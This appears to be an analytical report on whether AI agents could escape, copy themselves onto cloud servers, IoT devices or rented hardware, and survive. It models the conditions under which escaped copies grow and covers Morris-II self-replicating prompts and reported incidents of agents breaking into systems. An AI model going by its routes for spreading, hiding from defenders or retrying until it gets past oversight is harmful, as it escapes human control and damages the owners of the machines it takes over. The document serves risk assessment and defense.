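These lags allow a rough projection. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released. If the lag in hacking ability holds, some open-weight model should match Sol by early 2027. If the 2025 lag for gaming cards also holds, and applies to hacking, a model that fits on one card should follow by about the middle of that year. Defenders will also have newer models by then, so a model that matches Sol's hacking ability may not have the same success.

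Google's Gemma 4 family shows how much one developer can reduce a model's memory needs in a short time. In April 2026, Google released a 26-billion-parameter version for machines with dedicated AI hardware. In June it added a 12-billion-parameter version for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory, which are far more common than machines with a large graphics card. The smaller version needs less than half the memory, and Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that it performs close to the larger one on benchmarks. This is only one pair of models, and such benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a model can work through a long task without getting stuck.

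A copy does not strictly need a graphics card either. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running the 26-billion-parameter Gemma on an old storage server that cost less than $300 and has no GPU. The model is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only some of its parameters, here about 4 billion, for each piece of text. All 26 billion have to be in memory, but the processor does much less calculation.

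The server produced 5.2 tokens per second. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, on average about three-quarters of an English word. A thousand tokens took a little over three minutes. That speed is tolerable for a person asking questions, but an agent also has to read the output of every command it runs. The server read only 16 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens of error messages would take more than ten minutes to read.

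The inference software crashed at first because it relied on processor instructions that chips of that age do not have. Findley tried a free model, which came close to a solution but could not finish it, and Claude then took over. An AI spreading to old servers would keep running into problems like this one, and a model small enough to run on such a server may not be good enough to solve them.

### Fifteen television boxes

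In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether an AI could run on even cheaper hardware, internet-of-things devices. These are household goods with a small computer and a network connection, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. People own great numbers of them and rarely look after their security.

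They first tested whether such hardware can run a useful model. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports that they divided the same 26-billion-parameter Gemma among 15 TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory and costing about $55. No single box could hold the model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) explains that the researchers first rounded its parameters more coarsely to save space, then put one piece, or "shard", on each box. At half a byte per parameter, each piece would take up a little under 1 GB, leaving room for the box's own software.

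The model worked, at a reported 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed 1,000 tokens take

1,000 ÷ 0.39 = 2,564 seconds

or about 43 minutes. Findley's server ran the same model 13 times as fast and cost less than half as much as the 15 boxes together.

A split model is slow partly because it cannot produce its next token until every box has run its piece of the model. Its speed therefore depends on the slowest box and the connections between boxes. In a real infection, the boxes would mostly be in different homes. If each of the 14 hand-offs between boxes took 0.05 seconds, they would take 0.7 seconds per token in total, and even very fast boxes could not exceed about 1.4 tokens per second.

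The arrangement is also fragile. If each box is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together 86% of the time (0.99^15). At 95% each, the figure drops to 46%. An AI could keep spare boxes loaded with the same pieces, but then every copy would need more devices. Even without spares, a botnet of 600,000 devices, the size of Mirai at its peak, would hold only 40,000 copies of this model if every device had as much memory as a TV box. The cameras and routers that Mirai infected had far less.

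### Setting up the next device

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could prepare new devices. An agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) notes that the agent was installing Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, rather than a copy of itself. For the process to continue, the newly installed model would have to be able to prepare the next device, and Llama 3.1 8B is considerably weaker than Qwen3.5-9B.

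The agents improved when they could leave notes for later copies. About 45% of attempts to set up a model succeeded in the first generation, and as many as 84% did in later generations. The model was the same throughout, so the whole gain came from the notes. Red Code reports that advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference. Perhaps the small model already knew roughly what to do and mainly needed the exact steps for a particular device. If so, a person who released such a worm could supply those steps from the start, much as the Toronto team did.

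The researchers also tested the whole process by setting up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planting a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

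GLM-5.2 is too large to run on household devices, so an AI running on them would have to use a smaller model, and it would be slow. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates of 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second, 71 hours is enough to write about 100,000 tokens, which roughly indicates how much trial and error the job involves. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such copies to take days to double.

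An AI worm might avoid some of this delay by using its model only for unfamiliar hardware. For other devices, ordinary software could run the search and repeat a method that had already worked, as Mirai did. Zhou and Freeman also point out that a copy doesn't have to send its weights to each new device, because the device could download them from a public site. That would avoid using the copy's slow connection, but the site's operator could block the downloads once somebody recognised the pattern.

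### The forecast for the end of 2026

Since only GLM-5.2 could do the whole job and only smaller models fit on the devices, the danger depends on when a small model becomes as good as GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved. They project that, if that rate holds, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They think small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after.

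In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B had already copied itself onto machines with professional GPUs. The forecast is about a harder setting, in which the devices are weak and varied and none can hold the whole model.

The trend is plausible, given Epoch AI's figures, but it may not carry over to this task. A small model could catch up with GLM-5.2 on benchmarks and still make more mistakes over a long series of steps, which is where small models failed in this study. The target is also uncertain because it rests on five attempts by one model. Even a model that matched GLM-5.2 would only have matched its performance on a simplified network. Running on someone's TV box at a fraction of a token per second, it would need days to complete the same steps and might lose part of its hardware before it finished.

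As of early December 2026, the forecast has a few weeks left to come true. The November study *Self-Replicating Language Models* gives it some support, because two small open-weight models wrote a working means of replication. But their task did not involve taking over household devices, so the study does not settle whether the forecast is right.

### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the study on X. According to Nolan, Kurtzer complained that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines open, with no password or login, that they had told the AI programs to spread, and that their own testing software had launched the programs. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline claimed.

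The complaint about instructions is accurate but matters least, because Zhou and Freeman were testing ability, not inclination.

Open access is a more serious limitation, because the results apply only after an AI has got into a device. Mirai shows that many devices are easy to get into, but most of its targets were too weak to run a language model. The important number is how many devices are both easy to get into and powerful enough to hold part of a language model, and the experiment does not provide it.

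Kurtzer's point about the testing software may be the most damaging. An AI that spreads by itself has to start its successor and leave it able to do the same. If the researchers' software handles the launch, the experiment doesn't test a step where many real attempts might fail. In Palisade's main test, for instance, most of the copies that Claude Opus 4.5 started never gave an answer.

Each of these experiments makes the next stage more believable, but they used different models, and none of the models broke into a household device, ran on it and used it to install itself on another. Gemma ran on real TV boxes. The Qwen agent prepared eight types of hardware, but it installed Llama rather than itself. The worm that reached eight machines used GLM-5.2, and those machines were cloud computers imitating Android devices.

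Zhou and Freeman call their evaluations simplified and acknowledge that small models still make mistakes when they combine the steps. They also removed some security steps, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic expects systems that copy themselves to spread slowly and to depend on relatively insecure devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Zhou and Freeman claim that small models may be months away from this ability, and their results support a warning of that kind better than they support the precise date.

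### Copies that leave the model behind

An AI agent can also copy itself without copying a model. OpenClaw, a free harness that many people run as a personal assistant, stores each agent's instructions, character and notes on past work in a few text files totaling roughly 50 kilobytes. The model can be a commercial one that the agent reaches over the internet. A person, or the agent itself, could make a second agent that behaves like the first by copying the files to another computer, installing the harness and supplying an account with an AI company.

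The harness files total about 50 kilobytes and take 4 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second. They are about 12 times the size of the Code Red worm, while the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model, at half a byte per parameter, are about 270,000 times larger than the files. The harness can run on the cheapest rented server and on many hacked machines, including most of those that could never hold a model.

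This kind of copying demands less of an AI than any other. The agent doesn't have to steal weights from a developer, find a graphics card, or install inference software, which is the step where many of Palisade's runs failed. Each copy can also use the best model on the market. A TV box running its own weights could only run a small model, at less than a token per second, but the same box could send requests to a leading model and get answers in seconds.

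The agent has to pay for the model or get somebody else to. If each copy used $10 worth of the service a day (an assumed figure), 10,000 copies would need $100,000 a day. They could earn the money or use stolen accounts, but either would leave a trail of payments or complaints.

These copies would also depend completely on the AI company. If the company closes the account, the copy is left with text files and a harness that can't do anything without the model. The company also controls how the model behaves, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests stays in place, which would be a serious obstacle for an agent that had to keep asking it for help with break-ins.

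These copies would be easy to stop but not easy to find, because they would look much like the agents that millions of customers run, some of which rent servers or open accounts for legitimate reasons. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. To find other people's agents, an AI company would have to rely on patterns in their requests, such as many accounts with nearly identical instructions and no sign of a person in charge.

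Copies could also change suppliers, since a harness usually lets its user switch models by changing a setting. For now, few companies offer the strongest models, so those companies could stop most copies or leave them with weaker models by cutting off access. Open-weight models weaken that control because they lag the strongest models by only four months. Once an open-weight model is good enough for the job, any company that rents out computing power can offer it, so defenders would need many more firms to cooperate. An agent that could install such a model on its own machine would not need a supplier.

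### Prompts that copy themselves

Sometimes the only thing that spreads is a piece of text. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris-II, named after the 1988 Morris worm, to attack email assistants based on language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes its main component, an "adversarial self-replicating prompt", as a message with three parts: wording meant to make the model put the message's instructions ahead of the model's own, an instruction to repeat the whole message in its output, and an instruction to do something harmful.

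The attack exploits how some assistants look up old mail. The assistant stores each incoming message automatically. When it drafts a reply, it searches the stored messages for relevant ones and gives them to the model as background. If the poisoned message is among them, the model may follow its instructions and copy the whole message into the reply, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant then stores that reply, and the attack can repeat. The assistant must store, retrieve and process the message without supervision, but nobody has to click a link or open an attachment.

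Cohen and colleagues tested this in a closed setting with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. In one configuration, about one in five of the messages that an infected assistant wrote infected another. Outside the laboratory, the growth rate would also depend on how many people use a vulnerable assistant:

new infections per day = 0.2 × messages written per day × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant

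If an assistant wrote 20 messages a day and one recipient in twenty had a vulnerable assistant (both assumed figures), it would infect one other assistant every five days. The infection would grow only if the poisoned message stayed in the store and kept turning up in searches for more than five days.

The AI in this attack needs almost no skill. It does not plan or break into anything, and only has to be able to follow instructions and fail to reject the ones it should ignore. The attack is closer to a worm that infects AI systems than to an AI that has escaped, because every model stays on its provider's servers and keeps working for its owner, apart from the messages it passes along.

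Later researchers applied the idea to agents with more power. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 attacks that work through prompts, includes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. The self-spreading attacks in the survey got through more stages of an intrusion than any other group. But only two of the 36 attacks let the attacker keep sending new commands through the model itself. In some of the others, the prompt installed ordinary malicious software, which carried out the rest of the attack. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the work to agents on several platforms, again under controlled conditions.

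Providers can stop a self-spreading prompt in more places than they can stop an agent. Each copy has to contain the instructions, so an email company can filter messages for them. It can also change its assistant so that it no longer treats text from old mail as commands. A fix on the company's servers protects all its customers at once, avoiding the delay that let Code Red persist. Filters work less well if the model rewords the prompt each time it passes it on, and people who run harnesses on their own computers still have to update them themselves.

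## Whether escaped copies could survive and multiply

An escaped copy that never makes another lasts only until somebody finds it. A population of copies grows only if its reproduction number, R, is above one. For an AI that attacks one machine at a time, R is roughly

R = s × p × T / t

A copy survives for time T and spends time t on each attempt to copy itself to another machine, so it makes T / t attempts. Of the machines it tries, a share s are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. (This s is narrower than the unpatched share in the epidemic model.) An attempt on such a machine succeeds with probability p.

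Palisade's tests supply rough values for p and t. Its agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy, so let t be one hour. Among the models that produced any working copies, the success rate ranged from 6% to 81%. If a copy survives for ten days, it has time for 240 attempts. At a p of 6%,

R = s × 0.06 × 240 = 14.4 × s

and the population grows only if s is above about 7%. At 81%, growth needs an s of only about 0.5%, or one machine in 200.

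Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but the copies it made were Qwen models, so any further copying would have had Qwen's much lower success rate. Palisade tested closed models partly to estimate what open-weight models might achieve later, and the 81% is best read as that kind of estimate.

### How long a copy would last

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives newer figures than Palisade's ten days, drawn from more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security firm Mandiant during 2025. The median time between a break-in and its detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. The table shows how large s must be for growth at several values of T, with t still at one hour.

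| Time before removal | s needed at p = 6% | s needed at p = 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 35% | 2.6% |
| 10 days | 6.9% | 0.51% |
| 14 days | 5.0% | 0.37% |
| 122 days | 0.57% | 0.04% |

Mandiant's medians may understate T, the average survival time in the formula. They cover only the time until detection, and removal takes longer. A few very long intrusions can also pull the average far above the median. However, an AI copy might be detected sooner than the intruders in Mandiant's cases, many of whom were people working hard to stay hidden, because it would move gigabytes of data and keep a graphics processor busy.

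The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether escaped copies could survive. Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out about two days after they broke in. But *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations Claude entered during Anthropic's tests did not notice the intrusion.

The longest survival times come from machines that would be of limited use to an AI. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access to routers and similar network equipment. In some cases it stayed there for nearly 400 days, and it often survived restarts and standard clean-ups. Ordinary security software cannot run on such equipment, partly because the equipment has so little storage. For the same reason, an AI copy there could keep its harness but not its weights. A full copy needs a powerful machine, and the owner of such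 a machine has more reason to monitor it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes an attack takes a full hour on every machine, even one that could never run the model. A real attacker would first use ordinary software to rule out most machines. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is suitable, a quick check takes one second, p is 6% and T is ten days. Without checking, R would be 0.014, and the copies would soon die out. With perfect checking, a copy would spend about 17 minutes finding each suitable machine and an hour attacking it, so R would be about 11.

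An outsider usually can't see a machine's graphics card or all of its flaws, so no check is perfect. If one in twenty of the machines that passed the check were suitable, R would be about 0.7, still too low for growth. Whether the copies multiply therefore depends heavily on how well an AI can choose its targets, which Palisade did not test. Checking large numbers of machines also creates traffic that defenders can see.

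Defenders would also react. If s is 2%, p is 81% and T is ten days, R is 3.9 and the number of copies doubles about every 2.4 days. Growing from one copy to 1,000 would take a little over three weeks, whereas Slammer spread too fast for defenders to respond. If security companies learned to recognise the copies in those three weeks and owners began removing them within a day, R would fall to 0.39 and the population would shrink.

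The copies would also run out of targets. If owners cleaned their machines without fixing the flaws, growth with an R of 3.9 would stop once about 74% of the suitable machines had a copy. That could mean a few thousand copies or several million, depending on how many suitable machines there are.

Chance matters most when there are few copies. If copying attempts and removals happen at random but at steady rates, the probability that one copy's descendants all die out is 1/R for any R above one. With an R of 1.2, that is 83%, so a single escaped copy would probably die out. If a person released 20 copies on separate machines, the chance that they and their descendants all died out would be under 3% (0.83^20). An accidental escape of one copy could therefore fail even if a deliberate release of many copies of the same model would succeed.

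Palisade also built a public simulator of how such copies might spread. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, at Claude Opus's success rate, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in the test, so s is effectively 100%. If only one machine in 100 were suitable and the AI could not tell which one, the first copy would have about a 10% chance of making even one more in those twelve hours. Palisade calls the 13,000 an upper limit, and even that seems generous because every copy would need Opus's skill.

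### Paying for computers

An AI could also rent its hardware. Aguirre told Ortutay that once an AI was running on an outside cloud service, it could either hack more hardware or find money, such as Bitcoin. An AI that rents doesn't need vulnerable machines and can choose hardware that suits its model, but it has to keep paying.

Renting the hardware to run a copy costs a modest amount. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the rent for a graphics processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needs two faster processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour.

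Growth then depends on profit. Suppose a copy earns $50 a day, pays $36 a day in rent, and must pay a week's rent, $252, in advance to start another copy. With $14 left over each day, it can start a new copy every 18 days. The population grows if accounts last longer than 18 days on average before a cloud company closes them. If each copy earned less than its rent, all of them would stop when the money ran out. The $50 is an assumption, and earnings per copy would probably fall as more copies competed for the same work or the same victims.

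There is some evidence that models can do parts of this. The models in AISI's tests did well at these tasks apart from the identity check, but Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded in 2025 that the models they had examined were not yet a credible threat. Newer models do better. In a real setting, however, Claude Mythos 5 failed to raise enough money to buy a phone number. In Palisade's four-country chain, the researchers paid for the machines, so that experiment doesn't show whether an AI could cover its own costs.

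Human fraudsters can keep up false identities for a long time. Kutscher's 122-day median also applies to cases involving North Korean IT workers, who hide who they are to get remote jobs at foreign companies. An AI that could do the same work might go unnoticed for as long, but it would need to pass interviews and receive wages, and the North Korean workers have a government's support.

The best evidence is for stealing computing power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from other people's accounts, though they are not known to have run a model on them. Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection costs a worm's owner nothing if the worm runs on stolen computing power. Theft is therefore cheaper than renting, but it attracts more attention than paying on time, because the victim has a reason to investigate.

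An AI could also combine the two methods, renting one reliable machine to run its model and using hacked ones for everything else. Cutting off the rented machine would then disable the rest, unless the AI had set up a spare.

### Why removal could be hard

Police can sometimes stop a botnet by seizing the servers that control it. If every copy of an AI has its own weights and instructions, there is no such server to seize. According to Min, the researchers warned that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough once working copies existed elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman make the same point about household devices.

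The alliance that fought the Conficker botnet made it useless by cutting off its instructions, without having to clean millions of computers. An AI copy that plans its own next steps would keep working without instructions. Defenders would therefore have to remove the copies, and removing Conficker from infected computers was slow.

National borders would further slow anyone trying to shut the copies down, because police in one country can't simply switch off a computer in another. Palisade's agent copied itself into three more countries in under three hours, and Palisade warned in The Decoder that shutting down such an agent would be a "jurisdictional nightmare."

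Copies could also differ. Palisade's agents used several ways of moving the weights and set up each new machine a little differently, so a security program that looked for one exact pattern would miss some copies. In a minority of successful runs, the agent chose on its own to download the weights from Hugging Face. A network administrator could mistake that download for an employee getting a model for work.

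These differences have limits, because copies of one model also share its habits. Most of Anthropic's agents, for example, gave their code similar names. Unlike with a human criminal, defenders could run a captured copy in a laboratory, watch what it tended to do and search for the same behaviour elsewhere.

Even after a successful clean-up, anyone who had saved an open-weight model and its harness could keep starting new infections, as Mirai's operators did. Defenders would have to keep R below one for as long as somebody was willing to try again.

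### Why removal could be manageable

Some experts think the warnings go too far. One quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account of AI that spreads through household devices. Anthropic does sell AI and benefits when people think AI is powerful. But Zhou and Freeman also stressed that such a population might grow slowly, which they would have had little reason to do if they were exaggerating.

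Slow growth and the scarcity of suitable hardware are two of the defenders' main advantages. A copy would also use that hardware heavily. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, newly started inference software and searches of the network as signs of a copy. Companies that run AI models see most of these every day, but their administrators also tend to know which models are supposed to be running. An unexplained model uses up capacity that the company is paying for, which gives it more reason to act than the owners of old office computers infected with Conficker, who lost very little by ignoring it.

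Defenders could contain an escaped AI without finding every copy. Against a worm like the Toronto one, they could concentrate on the few powerful machines. If an AI spreads by renting computers, a cloud company can close its account in minutes without breaking into anything or going to a foreign court. The company can also require proof of identity before renting out powerful hardware.

That power helps only if the companies use it. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, a cloud company notices that some of its customers are probably advanced AIs. The company, or one of its employees, copies the AIs' weights and sells access to them, because reporting the AIs would mean losing the machines without compensation. No cloud company is known to have done this, but the incentive is realistic. A company would earn money from a rogue AI that pays its bills, and one in a country with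 weak enforcement might not investigate. Cutting off most of the supply of computing power would still greatly reduce the number of rogue AIs.

AI could also help owners fix flaws before a worm exploits them. Guan and colleagues suggest turning their worm into a tool that finds weaknesses and repairs them. This would lower s directly, for old flaws as well as new ones. It would help less against attackers who find a flaw first. Kutscher reports that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, an estimated seven days before a patch was available. Defenders would need AI that finds flaws before attackers do, and owners would need to install the repairs promptly.

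In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects the internet to become a kind of ecology in which some AI agents live off other people's machines. He suggests that people may have to release their own agents as "white blood cells" to fight them. Such agents might keep pace with a fast outbreak, but one that enters a stranger's computer to clean it is also breaking in, and a mistake in its design could spread as widely as the infection. Companies could get much of the benefit by running defensive agents on their own networks.

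Past botnets suggest that both sides are partly right. Defenders took control of Conficker away from its creators and helped to shrink Mirai, but neither program disappeared. People could probably also limit the number of escaped AI copies but not eliminate them. That would be tolerable if the remaining copies were weak.

### A forecast of 100,000 copies

*Rogue Replication Timeline* includes numbers that can now be compared with events. It branches off in mid-2026 from AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development. It puts the first AI able to replicate itself across cloud computers in early 2026. About six months later, somebody publishes the weights of a model capable enough to do this, and people start to release copies. Some do it carelessly, while others do it on purpose and supply cryptocurrency for the copies' first bills.

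By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. About 70% focus on earning money, legally or otherwise, and most of these send part of it to the people who released them. Another 20% carry out cyberwarfare, typically with a government's resources. A further 3% try to cause harm, and the remaining 7% have various other goals. Governments find that removing every copy would require closing most data centres, so they target the most harmful copies. The population reaches a million in early 2027, after a much stronger model leaks.

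No case like this is publicly known. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly as saying in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had released malware that copied itself with a local language model. Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical on October 9, by which date the scenario would have had many thousands of copies at large.

A few copies could run unnoticed, but 100,000 would be hard to hide. Renting one processor for each would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day. If they used stolen machines instead, thousands of owners would lose computing power they pay for. In the scenario, the public has already briefly panicked by this point, and governments have set up special teams.

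The scenario did better at predicting what models would be able to do. By May 2026, close to the date it gives for the first capable AI, Palisade had shown open-weight models breaking into easy targets and installing themselves. The scenario was wrong about what would happen next, perhaps because the models were too weak to survive outside a test or because hardly anybody released one. If copies had escaped and died out, that would be good evidence that R was below one, but if nobody tried to release one, the lack of spread in autumn 2026 is little evidence of how well a copy would do.

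### A nuisance or a danger

The scenario's author does not expect even a large population of this kind to be catastrophic by itself. In a discussion below the scenario, a reader objected that it underestimated how much power rogue AIs might gain by winning human followers. The author agreed that some might try, but thought a model near human level at many tasks would need too much hardware for the population to exceed a few million.

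In the scenario, the copies of late 2026 hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks on power grids and water systems fail. They can adjust their weights a little and improve their harnesses, but they lack the computing power to train a better model. If so, they would add to the work of the people who already fight online crime. Live Science found that experts worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control. A population in which 70% of the copies exist to make money would look much like this kind of automated crime.

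Numbers can make up for a lack of skill, though. If 100,000 copies each made one attack an hour and one attack in 100,000 did serious damage (both rates are assumptions), there would be 24 serious cases a day. The copies would also attack targets that human criminals tend to leave alone because they offer little money. The scenario's example is disaster relief, which is poorly defended for that reason.

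The damage also depends on what an attack reaches. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from a single security company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A swarm of mediocre attackers might never get into such a company, but it would need to succeed only once and would have many more chances than a single group of criminals.

Weak copies might also become more capable by switching models. In the scenario, most of the existing population switches to the stronger model within weeks of the leak. That part is plausible, because the harness, the stolen passwords and the rented accounts would all still work after the change. A copy could download a better open-weight model as soon as one appeared, if its hardware could run it. If defenders left a large population alone because it was only a nuisance, the network would already be in place for the next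 model, so it would be worth removing the copies before they did much harm.

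## The argument that risk is low until AI is near human level

If escape, copying and survival all take skill, people may have little to fear from an AI that is clearly worse at them than a human expert. The full argument has four premises:

1. To escape and survive, an AI has to complete a series of different tasks, such as getting hold of its weights, finding hardware, installing a copy and staying hidden.
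2. People oppose it at several points along the way.
3. Failing at any one task ends the attempt.
4. An AI well below human level is almost certain to fail at least one of the tasks.

The risk therefore stays low until an AI is near human level, which here means about as good as a skilled person at every task in the series. After that, the risk rises quickly.

Companies and testers have relied on parts of this argument to judge whether models are safe. OpenAI wrote in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It also listed "lack of autonomous capability" as one of five possible grounds for believing that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an assessment, based partly on measurements of what GPT-5 could do, of whether the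 model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR also had an AI review GPT-5's written reasoning, because a low test score is not evidence of safety if the model is failing on purpose. AISI argued more narrowly that a model that cannot do the individual steps of replication probably cannot replicate.

OpenAI expected its version of the argument to stop applying. In the same document, it warned that its systems would soon be able to create meaningful risk, so it would need reliable safeguards.

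### Why the threshold would be steep

If an AI completes each task with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing all n tasks is

P = p^n

| Success rate per task | 10 tasks | 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |

If an AI's success rate on single tasks rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing a series of ten rises from about one in ten to nine in ten. For a series of 40, the chance rises from about one in 7,500 to two in three. Someone who followed only the single-task scores could miss how much had changed.

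Tests on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company's network, roughly fit this pattern. A complete attack takes 32 steps. In tests that AISI reported in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, these averages would imply success rates of about 95% and 98% per step. The formula then predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish 22% of the time and Mythos Preview 46%. With ten attempts, chance could explain the differences between these predictions and the results. The real steps were not equally hard, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a small difference in reliability per step can separate a model that never finishes from one that sometimes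 does.

### What retries change

The formula assumes that an agent gets one try at each task. Real agents can often try again, and the Toronto worm took over most of its network that way. What matters is how much a failure costs. Suppose that an agent can retry without limit, but each failure has a probability d of alerting somebody who ends the whole attempt. The agent then completes a task before anyone stops it with probability

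p / (p + d(1 − p))

The table gives its chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

| Success rate per try | People notice no failures | They notice 1 in 10 | They notice half | They notice all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 39% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 78% | 31% | 11% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The threshold disappears if nobody is watching, because even an agent that fails half the time can keep trying until it succeeds. If people notice every failure, the table shows the same steep rise as before. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, that people oppose the AI. An AI far below human level could succeed on a neglected network but have almost no chance on a well-watched one.

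Running many agents in parallel has a similar effect. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each task has an 11% chance of completing ten tasks without retries, but the chance that at least one of 20 such agents does so is 90%. If the success rate per task is 50%, 1,000 agents have a 62% chance of producing at least one success. These figures assume that one agent's failure does not alert defenders to the rest.

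They also assume that the agents fail independently, which copies of the same model often won't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed tasks. If each of ten tasks had a 10% chance of being one that the model could never do, then even unlimited retries by a thousand copies, with nobody watching, would bring the chance of finishing all ten to only 35%, because every copy would get stuck on the same tasks.

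To retry usefully, an agent also has to notice that something went wrong and find another approach. METR's 2023 agents were bad at this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 study, suggests that newer models can do longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to mistakes. Models are therefore improving at the skills that weaken the argument.

### Objections to the premises

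Computer worms are a counterexample to this argument. The Morris worm could not plan, yet it spread across the United States in an evening. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that a human programmer did the skilled work in advance, that a worm needs only a few steps, and that it can run on almost any machine with the right flaw, while an AI needs hardware that can run its model. But this also means that the series of tasks can be short if a person prepares it.

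A better reply is that spreading is easier than surviving determined opposition or doing great harm. Conficker survived for years mainly because few owners of infected computers cared enough to remove it. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, but it had no way to respond when a researcher curbed it on its first day. Worms are good evidence that spreading takes no intelligence, but much weaker evidence about an AI that people are trying hard to stop.

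Another objection to the fourth premise is that an AI may need only a few of the skills that people associate with escape. An AI that spreads through hacked machines, for instance, would not need to be good at passing identity checks or doing paid work. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on how an AI could be dangerous without any science-fiction abilities, argues that such an AI needs "the right mix of capabilities" and does not have to beat humans at everything. The danger also depends on the AI's surroundings. The essay points out that the same AI could do very little in seventeenth-century London, but much more in a society where nearly anonymous customers can rent computing power.

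An escaping AI would still need every skill its route required, and models' skills are very uneven. METR expects the length of tasks that models can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. An AI would therefore come near human level at different times for different skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

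Models may become expert at breaking into computers well before they become good at surviving there, partly because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can check the result. A computer can check whether an agent has taken control of a machine, or whether a newly installed copy responds. Whether a copy has stayed hidden is harder to check, because a copy that nobody has noticed may get exactly the same signals as one that investigators are quietly watching.

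Good software can also make up for a weak model, as the Toronto team's prepared copying procedure did. If a person turned six of ten tasks into reliable software, an AI with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task would finish in 41% of attempts instead of 11%. The software would fail on machines its author had not planned for, and the AI would then need to be able to do the task itself. But an AI that spreads widely can abandon difficult machines and still spread through easier ones.

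A person who releases an open-weight model removes several tasks the AI would otherwise have to do, and can repair the software after a failed attempt and try again. The total risk therefore depends on the combined skill of the AI and the person helping it. An argument about what an AI could do alone may still be correct, but it is a poor guide to that risk.

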